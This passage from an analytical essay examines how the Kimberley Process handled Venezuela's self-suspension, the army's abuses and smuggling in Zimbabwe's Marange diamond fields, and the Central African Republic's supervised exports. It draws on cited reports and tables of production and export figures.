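In October, Global Witness noted in *Kimberley Process Must Expel Venezuela* (2007) that Venezuela was by then the only member that had not agreed to a review visit. At the Plenary a month later, as demands for expulsion grew, Venezuela handed over statistics and annual reports and agreed to a visit, according to Golan's *Venezuela Suspends Itself from the Kimberley Process* (2008). African delegations had helped by presenting the visit to Hernández as an offer of assistance.

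The visit was due by the end of March 2008. The KP put together a team and heard nothing until 28 March, when a letter of apology arrived through Venezuela's embassy in Angola, proposing dates between mid-April and mid-June. The KP chose 6 May. Venezuela again stopped responding, and the visit did not take place that day.

### A suspension on Venezuela's own terms

On 18 June 2008, at a KP meeting in New Delhi, Venezuela's ambassador to India announced that his country was suspending itself for at least two years. The industry was relieved. The president of the World Jewellery Confederation called the move "clever and commendable" in Rapaport's *Venezuela’s Defection*, and the KP avoided a messy expulsion. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness thought the KP would have expelled Venezuela if it had waited a little longer. He also asked who would monitor the diamonds that people were still mining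 there.

A team sent by the KP's chair visited Venezuela that October. The government controlled the programme, excluded civil society, and kept the team away from mining and trading areas. The team still corroborated many of Partnership Africa Canada's findings, according to Smillie. In its November communiqué, the Plenary called the visit successful because it had opened channels of communication (Kimberley Process, 2008).

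The same communiqué sets out the terms of the separation:

- Venezuela would neither export nor import rough diamonds for two years.
- It kept all its other rights, including its place in meetings and working groups.
- It would go on reporting its production.
- It could resume trade only after a review mission.

Venezuela gave up very little. It had officially exported nothing since 2005, so it lost no lawful business when trade halted, and it kept its seat in a body that decides by consensus. In 2009, Smillie reports, Venezuela insisted that the KP's draft of its yearly resolution for the UN General Assembly leave out any reference to Venezuela, and the resolution passed without one.

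Other countries put the suspension into law. An order in the Gazette of India (2008) banned rough diamond trade with Venezuela from December, and the world federation of diamond exchanges told its 29 members to avoid Venezuelan stones. Neither measure could do much to stop the trade in Venezuelan diamonds that were taken into Guyana and exported with Guyanese certificates.

### What happened to the diamonds

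Smillie's account is that little changed on the ground. Venezuela had said it would halt production, yet early in 2009 five diamond mining cooperatives had their leases renewed at CVG, the state mining company. The figures on the Kimberley Process's *Venezuela* page also show mining after the announcement:

| Year | Production, carats | Exports, carats | Export certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9,510 | 9,510 | 5 |
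| 2005 | 55,154 | 23,472 | 4 |
| 2006 | 27,598 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007 | 14,503 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008 | 9,381 | 0 | 0 |
| 2009 | 7,730 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 2,099 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011–2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020–2022 | 2,916 in total | 0 | 0 |
| 2023–2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are poor. The reported value of production is exactly the same for 2005 and 2006, $1,513,887.88, although the weight halved, so somebody probably copied one year's figure into the other. The numbers are also far below the campaigners' estimate. Even so, they are awkward for the government. Between 2005 and 2010 Venezuela reported mining about 93,000 carats more than it exported, and it never publicly accounted for the difference. The figures for 2006 and 2007 are also hard to reconcile with Hernández's statement that production had stopped.

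The zeros after 2010 are harder to interpret, because they could mean either that Venezuela reported no mining or that it reported nothing and the database shows an empty field as 0.00. Taken at face value, they would mean that a country with known diamond fields and working miners produced no diamonds for nine years.

When the two years ran out, Venezuela had met none of the important conditions for returning. The Kimberley Process (2010) communiqué from Jerusalem records that Venezuela's annual report and some of its statistics were missing again. Brazil passed on a message on Venezuela's behalf. The Plenary agreed to extend the self-suspension by a year if Venezuela filed the missing report. The 2012 Plenary in Washington set further requirements, which Venezuela also failed to meet. In 2013 the Kimberley Process attributed this to "unforeseen circumstances", had its website state clearly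 that Venezuela could not trade, and repeated that a full return required a review mission.

Venezuela returned to the KP in 2016, when Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates was chair. He made its readmission a central goal of his term, according to Brummer (2016), and travelled there in February. Venezuela also had a reason to return, as it wanted investment in its gold and diamond region after a collapse in the price of oil, which brought in 94 per cent of its export revenue. In November the members agreed unanimously to readmit the country, according to a Venezuelan government statement reported in *Venezuela rejoins global anti-‘blood diamonds’ group* (Gupta, 2016). It is unclear whether a review mission had inspected the country's controls by then, as the 2013 Plenary had required. The KP's country page dates the suspension from 2008 to 2016 but Venezuela's entry to 2021, without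 explaining the gap.

The government promised in 2016 to start issuing certificates again but had issued none through 2025. The Kimberley Process's *List of Participants* (2026) nonetheless includes Venezuela among the states that "meet the minimum requirements".

### How much a missing report tells

One missing report is weak evidence of anything. New Zealand was also behind with its statistics in November 2010, and that gave little reason to suspect a smuggling crisis there. A long run of missing reports is stronger evidence. Suppose each member has a one-in-four chance of failing to file properly in any quarter, roughly the share with faulty data in late 2005. If the lapses were independent, eight in a row would happen about once in 65,000 times. They aren't independent, because reorganising a single ministry can cause all eight. Two years without reports therefore suggest either that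 the controls have collapsed or that the government is hiding something, but other evidence is needed to tell which.

The difference shouldn't have mattered much to the KP. In both cases nobody in Caracas could account for the country's diamonds, and the Republic of Congo had lost its membership in 2004 for the same failure.

The Republic of Congo's own export figures exposed it, but Venezuela supplied nothing, so the KP had no exports to compare with production and no certificates to trace. This creates a bad incentive, because a government with something to hide could reasonably decide that reporting nothing is safer than reporting false figures.

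The Kimberley Process's *Final Communique* (2005) from Moscow mentions new internal guidelines for members that failed to submit statistics, with procedures that "could lead to the removal of a Participant". The procedures were not automatic, and nobody chose to apply them. After Gaborone, the membership committee spent a year discussing penalties short of expulsion and agreed on none. The Plenary adopted its broader guidelines on serious non-compliance only in November 2008, at the meeting that accepted Venezuela's self-suspension.

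Members had to agree before they could act against Venezuela, so any disagreement among them protected it. Under a fixed deadline, it would have been excluded unless they agreed to spare it. Such a rule would have needed to allow for clerical failures, or it might have shut China out of the diamond trade in 2005. A warning after two missed quarters and a final deadline after four would probably have been enough to separate Venezuela from members that were merely late.

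### Was engagement better than expulsion?

Namibia chaired the KP in 2009 and defended the arrangement in a letter that March. It promised to help Venezuela build controls over its small-scale mining and called the deal proof of "the willingness of the KP family to stand together". Kovanda had been more modest the year before, telling Rapaport that he thought the main achievement was having Venezuela back at the negotiating table and that "the fact that there's a problem doesn't mean that there's a solution".

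There was a decent case for patience with Venezuela. Its estimated output was less than 0.1 per cent of the 160 million carats mined worldwide in 2004, and its stones were unlikely to be financing rebels. Expulsion would not have stopped smugglers who were already working without certificates. Partnership Africa Canada called for expulsion in 2006 but stopped pressing for it in 2007 because it thought engagement would do more good.

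It changed its mind again in May 2008, after the missed visit. Smillie argued that Russian and Canadian diamonds were unlikely to be conflict diamonds either, and that the KP still expected those countries to meet its standards.

The order of events also counts against Namibia's defence. Venezuela produced its overdue reports and agreed to a visit in November 2007, when members were facing calls to expel it. It suspended itself in June 2008, weeks after campaigners renewed those calls. Once the Plenary had accepted the self-suspension, Venezuela no longer faced expulsion, and within two years its reports had lapsed again. According to Smillie, there had been little substantive contact since 2008 and the promised assistance never came. Diplomacy seems to have worked only while expulsion was a real possibility. But this is one country, and its government may have had reasons unrelated to the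 KP.

Expulsion might not have reformed Venezuela either. The Republic of Congo reformed partly to regain its place in the lawful trade, but Venezuela's recorded exports in 2004 were worth only $381,000. Some in the industry also told Rapaport privately that certain officials might prefer to stay outside the KP, where they could keep collecting bribes. Expulsion would at least have stopped the KP from listing Venezuela as compliant when it has not certified a diamond in twenty years.

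The KP probably had more influence over the smuggling in Guyana, which still exported officially and needed other members to accept its certificates. The KP would not have needed Venezuela's consent to check whether Guyana's own mines could have produced what Guyana exported. But according to Other Facets, the KP team that reviewed Guyana never went to the border areas where Partnership Africa Canada had reported the smuggling. When the group's investigators returned to Santa Elena in May 2008, diamonds were still crossing the border.

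## Zimbabwe, 2008 to 2011: a critical review and a disputed response

Zimbabwe, unlike Venezuela, let KP reviewers into its diamond fields. In 2009 the review team returned with accounts of soldiers killing miners, raping women and smuggling stones, and it recommended suspending Zimbabwe. KP members did not follow the recommendation and spent the next two years arguing over the terms on which Zimbabwe could sell the diamonds.

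### The army takes over Marange

The Marange field lies in eastern Zimbabwe, near the Mozambican border. After its discovery in 2006, 15,000 to 20,000 unlicensed miners rushed there and foreign buyers followed, according to International Crisis Group's *Time to Rethink the Kimberley Process* (2010). In early 2007 police moved in, and they seemed to have illegal mining under control by mid-year. A KP review team also visited that year and concluded that Zimbabwe met the minimum requirements.

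By late 2008 tens of thousands of diggers were back. In October the army sent in more than 800 soldiers, and *Reap What You Sow* (2012) records that ground troops and helicopter gunships killed over 200 miners. Soldiers then mined the field themselves or forced local people, including children, to dig for them.

The stones soon turned up abroad. Partnership Africa Canada (2009) wrote that diamonds were leaving Zimbabwe "by the bucketload". Many international dealers had buying offices in Manica, just across the border in Mozambique, which was not a KP member. Smillie mentions arrests in Dubai and India over large volumes of easily identifiable Zimbabwean diamonds.

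### Five days in the diamond fields

Months of argument delayed the KP's review mission, which visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July 2009. The mission had ten members, according to Human Rights Watch (2009). The Zimbabwean reported that they included officials from Liberia, the United States and Namibia, as well as people from industry and campaign groups. One member was Cecilia Gardner of the World Diamond Council.

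The KP kept the report confidential, but journalists obtained it. Golan (2009), in *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP*, describes what the team saw, including scars from dog bites and three soldiers overseeing illegal miners as they washed gravel. An Associated Press story in the Taipei Times (2009) adds testimony. Most illegal miners ran when the team approached, but seven said they worked for soldiers who let them keep 10 per cent of the proceeds, and that they had all seen people killed. Women said that officers had raped them repeatedly in custody.

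The team also examined the paperwork. At least five government agencies handled each export, but the system still missed some of Marange's production. According to the report, recorded production exceeded exports by 205,845 carats in 2007 and 470,084 in 2008, or 30 and 59 per cent of the country's output. Golan described the 2008 stones as suspected of being smuggled out. Some may have been in government stores, since the KP later asked for an audit of the stockpile from those years. But stones that soldiers carried straight to Mozambique probably never entered the production figures, so the real losses could have been larger than the gap.

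The team concluded that information from the authorities "was false, and likely intentionally so", and that the government knew police and soldiers ran smuggling syndicates and let them continue. It therefore judged that the smuggling was "on the account of" Zimbabwe itself. It thought the syndicates had probably existed since formal production began in 2007, the year another KP team approved the country's controls.

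The team's main recommendation was that Zimbabwe admit its non-compliance and suspend its own trade until the KP was satisfied. It also asked the KP's membership committee to consider suspending Zimbabwe for at least six months, and called on South Africa, Namibia and Botswana to act together against smuggling.

This mission did much better than the KP teams that visited Guinea and Venezuela. It reached the mines, talked to diggers and victims, and compared what they said with the official account. Campaigners had already documented much of what it found, so it knew where to look.

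### Facts, definitions and willingness to act

The debate that followed mixed up three questions: whether the KP knew what was happening in Marange, whether its rules covered abuses by a government, and whether members were willing to act. A review mission can settle only the first.

The facts were largely settled by November 2009. The Plenary accepted the finding of "credible indications of significant non-compliance", and Zimbabwe acknowledged in a letter that it did not comply. Nobody knew how many stones soldiers had smuggled, but deciding whether to suspend Zimbabwe didn't require a precise figure.

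Zimbabwe relied mainly on the definition of conflict diamonds, which covers only stones that fund rebels. As the mission began, the mining secretary, Thankful Musukutwa, pointed out that Zimbabwe had no armed conflict and no rebel army (AFP's *Zimbabwe Denies Marange Diamonds Allegations* (2009)). The reviewers agreed that Marange's stones fell outside the strict definition. Further inspection could not have changed that, because the dispute was about what the definition meant.

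International Crisis Group concluded that the KP had no legal basis to ban the diamonds and depended on Zimbabwe's agreement. That conclusion gives too much weight to the definition of conflict diamonds. The definition was a reasonable answer to the charge of violence but not to the charge of smuggling, because participants must also run effective internal controls, whether or not rebels are involved. The KP had removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 without tracing any stones to rebels. The 2009 team reasoned in much the same way, arguing that traffickers could easily bring conflict diamonds into a place as lawless as Marange and export them as Zimbabwean.

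Smillie thought that human rights were part of the KP's mandate anyway. He asked why else the mission would have discussed them, and why else the KP would then have called for soldiers to leave the fields. His argument isn't conclusive, because the KP could have wanted to remove soldiers who ran smuggling syndicates just to control smuggling. Some members rejected his reading. In 2009 China insisted that the KP's draft resolution for the UN General Assembly drop every reference to human rights.

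The real obstacle was political will, which JCK reported that certain influential governments lacked when it came to disciplining Zimbabwe. Smillie attributes Zimbabwe's continued membership to strong support from South Africa and other neighbours. Namibia held the KP chair that year, and its representative, Bernhard Esau, had to deny having said that action against Zimbabwe would not be taken seriously.

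### The joint work plan

The Plenary met in Swakopmund, Namibia, and on 5 November 2009 adopted a joint work plan instead of a suspension. The plan, set out in full in the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision*, required a KP Monitor acceptable to both Zimbabwe and the KP to examine and certify every shipment from Marange before export. Until someone held that post, Zimbabwe could not lawfully export anything from Marange.

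Murowa and River Ranch, the country's other two mines, could keep exporting. Earlier KP embargoes had covered whole countries. Exempting some mines lets officials pass off stones from the banned field as those mines' production. Crisis Group thought that a sudden rise in exports from these much smaller mines would expose this. But the mines minister, Obert Mpofu, stopped all diamond exports until August 2010.

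Zimbabwe also promised to license small-scale miners, tighten the border with Mozambique, and let an independent auditor trace its production and sales since 2007. The army was to withdraw "as investors take occupation and implement security on site". That wording set no date and let soldiers stay wherever there was no investor.

Gardner defended the plan as robust. She told JCK that Venezuela had "just walked away" and that she thought it much more important to keep Zimbabwe engaged. The US State Department said it expected the KP to suspend Zimbabwe if the plan was not thoroughly implemented. Global Witness and its allies preferred the plan to the status quo but objected that it did not mention the army's central role in mining and smuggling. Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness also doubted that one monitor could do much.

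Martin Rapaport, a prominent diamond trader who had helped design the KP, was angrier. In a letter that December, which Smillie quotes, he accused the World Diamond Council of hiding from its own trade that "Marange blood diamonds" had gone to the cutting centres with KP certificates.

### One monitor and a large field

In February 2010 the KP appointed Abbey Chikane, the South African who had led the 2004 mission to Brazzaville, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Kimberley Process and the Chiadzwa Diamonds in Zimbabwe*. The plan gave him "unhindered access" and called for visits at least monthly or at Zimbabwe's invitation. By June he had made two visits, both organised by the government, according to Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*.

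The monitor was to certify shipments and report on the plan, but he had no mandate to investigate killings. Smillie says the terms of reference left out almost all the controversial topics. Certification is also limited because a monitor at the point of export can examine only the stones that officials bring him, and smuggled stones leave by other routes.

Mbada and Canadile, two joint ventures between the state and little-known South African companies, were mining a small part of the field. In March Chikane found that neither met KP standards. In June he reported that Zimbabwe had satisfied the minimum requirements, "based on evidence provided by the government of Zimbabwe and private investors" and his own assessment (Mail & Guardian's *Zim meets diamond trade standards, says monitor* (2010)). He thought the army should leave slowly, to avoid chaos in the fields.

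Human Rights Watch reached the opposite conclusion that month. A community leader told its researchers that the army still held perhaps 95 per cent of the field, and a senior mines official believed that as much as 60 per cent of Marange's diamonds left illegally. These were personal estimates, and soldiers and police had kept the researchers out of the field. But the researchers were also told that Mbada staff had moved some 300,000 carats to Harare airport without telling the agencies that were supposed to control exports. The government stopped the sale only after Mbada's chairman advertised it in the newspapers.

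Chikane also failed to protect a source. On 25 May he met Farai Maguwu, the director of a local research group, who told him about smuggling and abuses. Two days later police and intelligence agents raided Maguwu's office, and police then beat and detained his relatives. Maguwu gave himself up on 3 June and spent more than five weeks in custody, accused of giving Chikane false information. Chikane said that "some naughty intelligence person" had opened his bag and copied private emails from KP members. Maguwu's treatment probably discouraged others in Marange from reporting what they knew.

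### Deadlock in Tel Aviv and two supervised sales

At the KP meeting in Tel Aviv in June 2010, the United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union opposed resuming exports. Most African states, Brazil, China, India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supported it (Marange Diamonds Zimbabwe, *Kimberley Process Marange*, 2010). Three days of talks produced no agreement. Rapaport's *Can KP Stay Viable?* described the outcome as, in effect, a rejection of Chikane's report.

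In 2009 the consensus rule had protected Zimbabwe, because friendly governments could block its suspension. Once the work plan had made exports conditional, the same rule let a few Western governments keep the restrictions in place by withholding consent. But they could not stop a government willing to ignore the KP, and IPS's *Doubts Over Zimbabwe Diamonds* (2010) reports that Zimbabwe had already announced it would export immediately.

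Participants reached a compromise in St Petersburg in July. Zimbabwe could make two exports of stones that Mbada and Canadile had mined since 28 May, once Chikane had certified them, and a new review mission would visit before any further exports (Rapaport's *KP Reaches Agreement with Zimbabwe*). Golan reported that heavy pressure from the diamond industry had forced the minority to accept. Zimbabwe's former opposition, by then sharing power with Robert Mugabe's party, had also urged Western governments to give way because the country badly needed the money.

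The August auction sold 900,000 carats for an estimated $46 million, or about $51 a carat, and an Indian importer bought 83 per cent. Zimbabwe sold at least 400,000 carats more in September. Rapaport's trading network had told its members to boycott the August sale, and two European banks later refused to finance purchases of Zimbabwean diamonds, but these steps did little to deter buyers in Asia.

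Members of the mission that visited in August could not agree on what they had seen. According to *KP in a Concealed PR* (Golan, 2010), a press release that was briefly online reported no evidence of recent abuses and a considerable drop in smuggling. One participant told JCK that pressure on Zimbabwe had worked. However, Human Rights Watch (2010) reported that officials had routinely obstructed the team, which makes the team's failure to find abuses much less reassuring.

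In November the Jerusalem Plenary also ended without agreement. On the last day the United States accepted language allowing exports, but Canada, Australia and the European Union blocked the deal (JCK's *Kimberley Process Plenary Again Ends in Stalemate*). Chikane reportedly went back to Zimbabwe to certify diamonds anyway, and Global Witness accused him of exceeding his mandate (*Industry must refuse Zimbabwe diamonds certified by rogue monitor*, 2010).

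The two sides had hardened their positions by the time the UN General Assembly debated the KP that December. Zimbabwe's delegate described critics as "blinded by racism and brutal power", although his government had admitted non-compliance a year earlier. Russia complained that the KP's mandate was shifting and warned against politicising it. Canada called Zimbabwe's reforms "piecemeal", while the European Union saw "significant progress" but wanted more action on smuggling (United Nations' *General Assembly Reaffirms Strong, Ongoing Support for Kimberley Process*).

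### A chair acts without consensus

Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo became chair in 2011. On 19 March he told Zimbabwe that Mbada and Canadile could export diamonds at once, except those stockpiled between 2007 and 2009. He said he had decided this because consensus was clearly out of reach. *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* (Rukuni, 2011) reports that the United States threatened to publish the names of companies that bought the stones, and that Canada still considered them illegal.

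Yamba tried again on 23 June, after a meeting in Kinshasa. Most participants endorsed his text, but the United States, Canada and the European Union objected, JCK reported. By then nearly everyone agreed that the two mines should be able to export. They disagreed over safeguards, above all for the local activists who reported to the KP from Marange. Mpofu told the Kinshasa meeting that the appointment of the activists' representative was "null and void" because it lacked consensus (Mines and Communities), though he evidently did not apply that standard to Zimbabwe's exports. The campaign groups walked out.

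Importing countries had all followed the chair's notice removing the Republic of Congo, but they split over Yamba's notice. Some treated Marange diamonds as lawful and others treated them as contraband.

### The Kinshasa decision

The Plenary finally agreed on 1 November 2011, again in Kinshasa. The European Union brokered the deal after the United States signalled that it would soften its stance, according to IDEX Online. A World Diamond Council statement, reposted as Core Sector Communique's *World Diamond Council welcomes agreement in Kinshasa enabling export of rough diamonds* (2011), lists the terms:

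- Mbada and Marange Resources (formerly Canadile) could export immediately.
- Other mines could follow once monitors had verified them.
- Chikane would share the monitoring with Mark Van Bockstael of the World Diamond Council.
- Approved mines would give the monitors their production data.
- Local campaigners would have access to the field.

The council called the agreement "a real milestone". The campaign groups, which had boycotted the meeting, said in a Global Witness statement that the KP had thrown away its main leverage because exports no longer depended on the work plan. They also noted that local activists kept their access but lost the official status that was meant to protect them.

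The campaigners' complaint about leverage is easier to judge against what the plan had asked for:

| Work plan, 2009 | Deadline | Situation in November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Army leaves the field | None | Still deeply involved in mining, according to campaigners |
| Licences for small-scale miners | June 2010 | No progress, according to campaigners |
| Audit of stones mined in 2007–2009 | March 2010 | Campaigners still asking what would happen to the stockpile |
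| Follow-up review mission | March 2010 | Visited in August 2010 |
| Monitor certifies every shipment | Immediate | Two agreed sales in 2010, then disputed certification |

The monitors verified new mines quickly. They approved a third operator, Anjin, on 17 November, according to the *Zimbabwe 2011 Annual Report to Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* by Zimbabwe's Ministry of Mines and Mining Development. The ministry reported exports of 7.2 million carats that year under 148 certificates, of which 64 were for the Emirates and none for the United States or Canada. The figures cover all the country's mines and don't show how much was exported before the November decision.

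### What the monitor achieved

Chikane's main achievement was to open a legal channel for some of the diamonds. At least 1.3 million carats went on sale in 2010 under the St Petersburg deal, which required his certification. The field was then producing about six million carats a year. Controls inside the companies' compounds probably improved too, since even the European Union acknowledged progress. Supporters of engagement could fairly add that no outsider would have had a right to inspect Marange if Zimbabwe had left the KP.

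It is harder to credit him with reducing the violence. Human Rights Watch found fewer killings by 2010, but it dated the worst killings to the army's first month in the field, more than a year before his appointment. He also never had a reliable count of what Marange produced. In March 2011 Rukuni cited reports of 1 to 2.5 million carats a month, or 12 to 30 million a year, while the ministry reported 8.7 million for the whole country in 2011. Monitoring ended with the Washington Plenary of 2012. The KP's American chair, Gillian Milovanovic, said Zimbabwe had completed what was required and made a "significant good faith effort" (Rubel & Ménasché).

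### Global Witness leaves

Global Witness, which had helped to found the KP, withdrew on 5 December 2011. It said the KP had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, rule-breaking by Venezuela, and corruption and violence in Zimbabwe. It also feared that revenue from Marange would fund violence at Zimbabwe's next election. Its founding director, Charmian Gooch, wrote that the Kinshasa decision had turned the KP into "a cynical corporate accreditation scheme". She concluded that voluntary schemes could not work where companies and countries competed for minerals.

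The World Diamond Council replied that the KP "does have teeth", and that nobody can contribute to a process after leaving it. Smillie, who had left in 2009, thought the group's critique was "99% accurate", but he considered the KP ineffective rather than outdated. Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011) reprints all three statements.

Global Witness wanted laws requiring the diamond trade to undergo independent audits and publish regular disclosures. Audits might have established how many diamonds soldiers were taking out of Marange, and a legal duty could have bound companies regardless of what the KP decided. But better information alone would probably not have led the members to suspend Zimbabwe, because they already had their own team's report when they declined to do so.

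## Central African Republic from 2013: suspension and supervised exports

In 2013, armed groups funded partly by diamonds overthrew the Central African Republic's government, so the country could not argue, as Zimbabwe could about Marange, that no rebels were involved. The KP suspended its diamond trade two months later. When exports from some areas resumed in 2016, a team of outsiders had to approve each parcel before it left, which is the closest the KP has come to independent checking.

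### Rebels who become the government

The KP had faced a similar problem ten years earlier. Beevor (2024), in *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task*, recounts that François Bozizé's rebels exploited diamonds before they captured the capital, Bangui, in 2003. The KP suspended the country for two months, then readmitted it. Bozizé was president by then, so his men's diamonds no longer counted as conflict diamonds.

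Other armed groups preyed on the diamond mines in 2009 and 2010. According to the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *Real Care is Rare* (2019), the KP took no action because members read its mandate as covering only rebels actively fighting a government. Those groups later formed a coalition called Séléka, which took Bangui in March 2013.

This time the KP acted quickly. Its South African chair, Welile Nhlapo, called for extra vigilance on 18 April and then asked members to approve a suspension in writing. Nhlapo (2013), in *Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic [Temporary Suspension]* lists 19 supporters, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). JCK reported that nobody objected, and the suspension took effect on 23 May.

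The case fitted the KP's definition of conflict diamonds because a rebel movement was profiting from them. But the KP suspended the country because it could not meet the minimum requirements and conditions there made extra verification unfeasible, according to a notice from the Antwerp industry body AWDC (*Kimberley Process Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic (Temporary Suspension)*). Members therefore did not have to decide whether Séléka's fighters still counted as rebels. Their leader, Michel Djotodia, had made himself president, so they could have claimed to be the government, as Bozizé's fighters had. The question no longer arose after a transitional government replaced Djotodia in January 2014. Former Séléka commanders and their opponents, the anti-balaka militias, went on taxing mines as rebels.

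### Trade under the full ban

The country exported 371,000 carats of diamonds worth $62.1 million in 2012, about half of its total exports by value, according to Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels*. Official exports fell to zero, but miners kept digging. By June 2014 the Kimberley Process had evidence of Central African stones in international shipments. Its *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014) asked importing countries to photograph suspicious parcels so that experts could compare them with the usual mix of stones, or "footprint", of Central African production.

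Belgian authorities seized one such consignment in Antwerp. Its certificate gave the DRC as the origin, and it had travelled through Dubai. Investigators believed that associates of Badica, one of the CAR's main buying houses, had bought the stones in Séléka-controlled areas and smuggled them out through the DRC. The UN imposed sanctions on Badica and its Belgian sister company in August 2015. A former UN investigator told Beevor that other companies also bought from rebels and that Badica was "just the biggest".

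The seizure shows that an alert importer could catch smuggled stones. It also shows how the suspension could fail, since smugglers only needed a certificate from a neighbouring country that was still allowed to trade.

### How a region could reopen

In June 2015, after a review mission to the country, the KP agreed to let exports resume from "compliant zones". Each zone was a sub-prefecture, a local administrative district. The Kimberley Process' *Operational Framework for Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* sets four tests for a zone:

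- The government controls it, through officials, police and a special anti-fraud unit.
- There is no evidence of systematic activity by rebels or armed groups that affects controls on diamonds.
- People and goods can move freely.
- The government has put the required monitoring in place.

A national committee of officials, industry and local civil society proposed each zone and justified its choice. A KP Monitoring Team, drawn from governments, industry and civil society, then accepted or rejected the proposal. If the two bodies disagreed, the zone stayed closed, and either could later withdraw its approval on its own. Disagreement therefore kept the country's diamonds off the market, whereas elsewhere in the KP it usually protects the state under suspicion.

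The government had to supply the coordinates of mining areas and, every six months, figures for production, sales, transfers and stocks. Officials were to photograph every diamond before it left a zone, then send the diamond to Bangui under escort in a tamper-resistant bag. With the stock figures, the team could in principle have calculated a full material balance, which the KP's ordinary statistics don't allow.

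The framework had one serious gap, which was that buying houses could still purchase stones from closed zones if they stored them separately and did not export them. A rebel commander who taxed a mine would therefore get his money even if the stones never left Bangui. Amnesty International (2015) found that the largest traders had bought diamonds worth several million dollars without adequately checking for links to armed groups. The framework required a forensic audit before any existing stockpile could be exported, but by then the buyers had already paid for the stones.

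Berbérati became the first compliant zone in April 2016, and the team approved its first shipment that June. By 2019 there were eight compliant zones, all in the south-west.

### From approval before export to checks afterwards

Until late 2019 the government could issue a KP certificate only after the Monitoring Team approved the parcel. The team examined the paperwork and compared the stones' sizes, qualities and photographs with the expected footprint. This method had some scientific basis, because the country's western and eastern deposits yield distinguishable mixes of stones, so a parcel from the rebel-held east might not match the footprint.

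Parcels sometimes waited one to three months in Bangui for approval, according to Beevor, because the team was short of resources and faced logistical problems. Rapaport reported that the KP cut the approval time from two weeks to one. Both accounts may be right, since the team examined parcels monthly and a dealer could wait weeks for an examination to start. Buying houses had money tied up in the waiting stones, so they sent only some of their diamonds through the legal channel.

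At the New Delhi Plenary in November 2019, the United States proposed encouraging legal exports by letting the government certify shipments from the eight zones by itself, with the team checking photographs and documents after the stones had left. The World Diamond Council's *WDC to continue advocating for the strengthening of the scope* (2019) acknowledged that this would shift some of the work of verifying origin to importers. The KP adopted the change as a one-year trial, but it remained in place until 2024.

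A former member of the team told Beevor that the new checks were extremely ineffective. The photographs were often too poor to assess, and they could arrive several months late, by which time dealers had dispersed the stones. Team members also suspected that smugglers had learned the footprint and were assembling parcels to match it. Smugglers could have done the same under the earlier system, but the team could have stopped a parcel then.

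### Official exports and estimates of smuggling

The 2012 and 2016 figures below come from Beevor. The later figures come from the *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2745 (2024)* (2025) by the UN Panel of Experts, which investigates breaches of UN sanctions on the country.

| Period | Official exports, carats | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 365,917 | Ordinary KP rules |
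| June 2013 to May 2016 | 0 | No legal exports |
| 2016 | 10,653 | Approval before export |
| 2020 | 50,410 | Checks after export |
| 2022 | 115,607 | Checks after export |
| 2024, to mid-December | 112,807 | Checks after export, then full lifting in November |

Exports more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 with no new zones, which suggests that the wait for approval had been holding them back. But a new buying house also opened, the UN lifted its sanctions on Badica in 2021, and the army pushed armed groups out of many mining areas. Some of the increase may have been eastern stones that the weaker checks let through.

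The best public estimate of smuggling is in *Illicit diamond flows from the Central African Republic* (2022) by Verbruggen, a researcher at the International Peace Information Service (IPIS) in Belgium. The paper uses a material balance, subtracting legal exports from estimated production, and ignores stocks, assuming that traders need cash quickly.

| Yearly average | Mined | Exported | Smuggled | Share smuggled |
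|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 359,000 | 30,000 | 329,000 | 92% |
| 2019–2020 | 200,000 | 35,000 | 165,000 | 83% |

Verbruggen gives a five-year total of 1,217,000 smuggled carats, worth $183 million to $243 million, and Beevor repeats almost the same values. But Verbruggen's yearly figures add up to 1,317,000 carats, which would be worth $198 million to $263 million at the $150 to $200 a carat he assumes.

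The drop in smuggling after 2018 may not be real. Verbruggen's figure for 2016–2018 is the midpoint of a UN estimate that ranged from 267,000 to 451,000 carats. His later figure is close to the result of a 2019 field survey that covered only the west, which researchers extrapolated to the whole country. Mining may have declined, or the difference may come from the change in method.

The volume of smuggling probably grew after the suspension, not only its share of a smaller trade. Estimates of the share smuggled before the suspension range from about 10 to 40 per cent. With legal exports of 366,000 carats, that implies 41,000 to 244,000 smuggled carats a year. The estimate for 2016–2018 is above that range.

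More recent claims are harder to believe. In 2024, sources including government officials told the UN panel that possibly 90 per cent of the country's gold and diamonds still left illegally. If that were true of diamonds alone, the 112,807 carats exported legally that year would imply production of about 1.1 million carats, far more than any estimate of the country's output. If miners produced between 187,000 carats, as in the 2019 survey, and 451,000, the top of the UN range, smugglers took 40 to 75 per cent. Traders in Garoua-Boulaï, a Cameroonian border town on a well-known smuggling route, also told the panel that they had received much less gold and fewer diamonds over the previous two years.

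Smuggled diamonds usually left the country through Cameroon. A former UN investigator told Beevor that illicit sellers typically took 10 to 20 per cent of their stones to the official office in Bangui and sold the rest across the border. The small legal sale kept a dealer's papers in order. Partnership Africa Canada reported in 2016 that conflict diamonds were entering international trade through Cameroon, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Conflict Diamonds from CAR Entering International Markets via Cameroon*.

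However, Cameroonian certificates probably covered only a small part of this trade. The Kimberley Process lists Cameroon's production for 2025 as 15,382 carats at an average of $16 per carat, while Central African exports in 2012 averaged $167. If Cameroon's earlier figures were similar, hundreds of thousands of valuable stones would have stood out in them. Most must have left without papers or received certificates elsewhere, as the Antwerp consignment did.

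### Did checking every parcel work?

The Monitoring Team had more power than the KP had given any earlier reviewers. Zimbabwe's monitor had at first worked alone, while this team included governments, industry and civil society, and could keep a whole region closed. The consensus rule also allowed members who doubted the government to block a proposal to add more zones.

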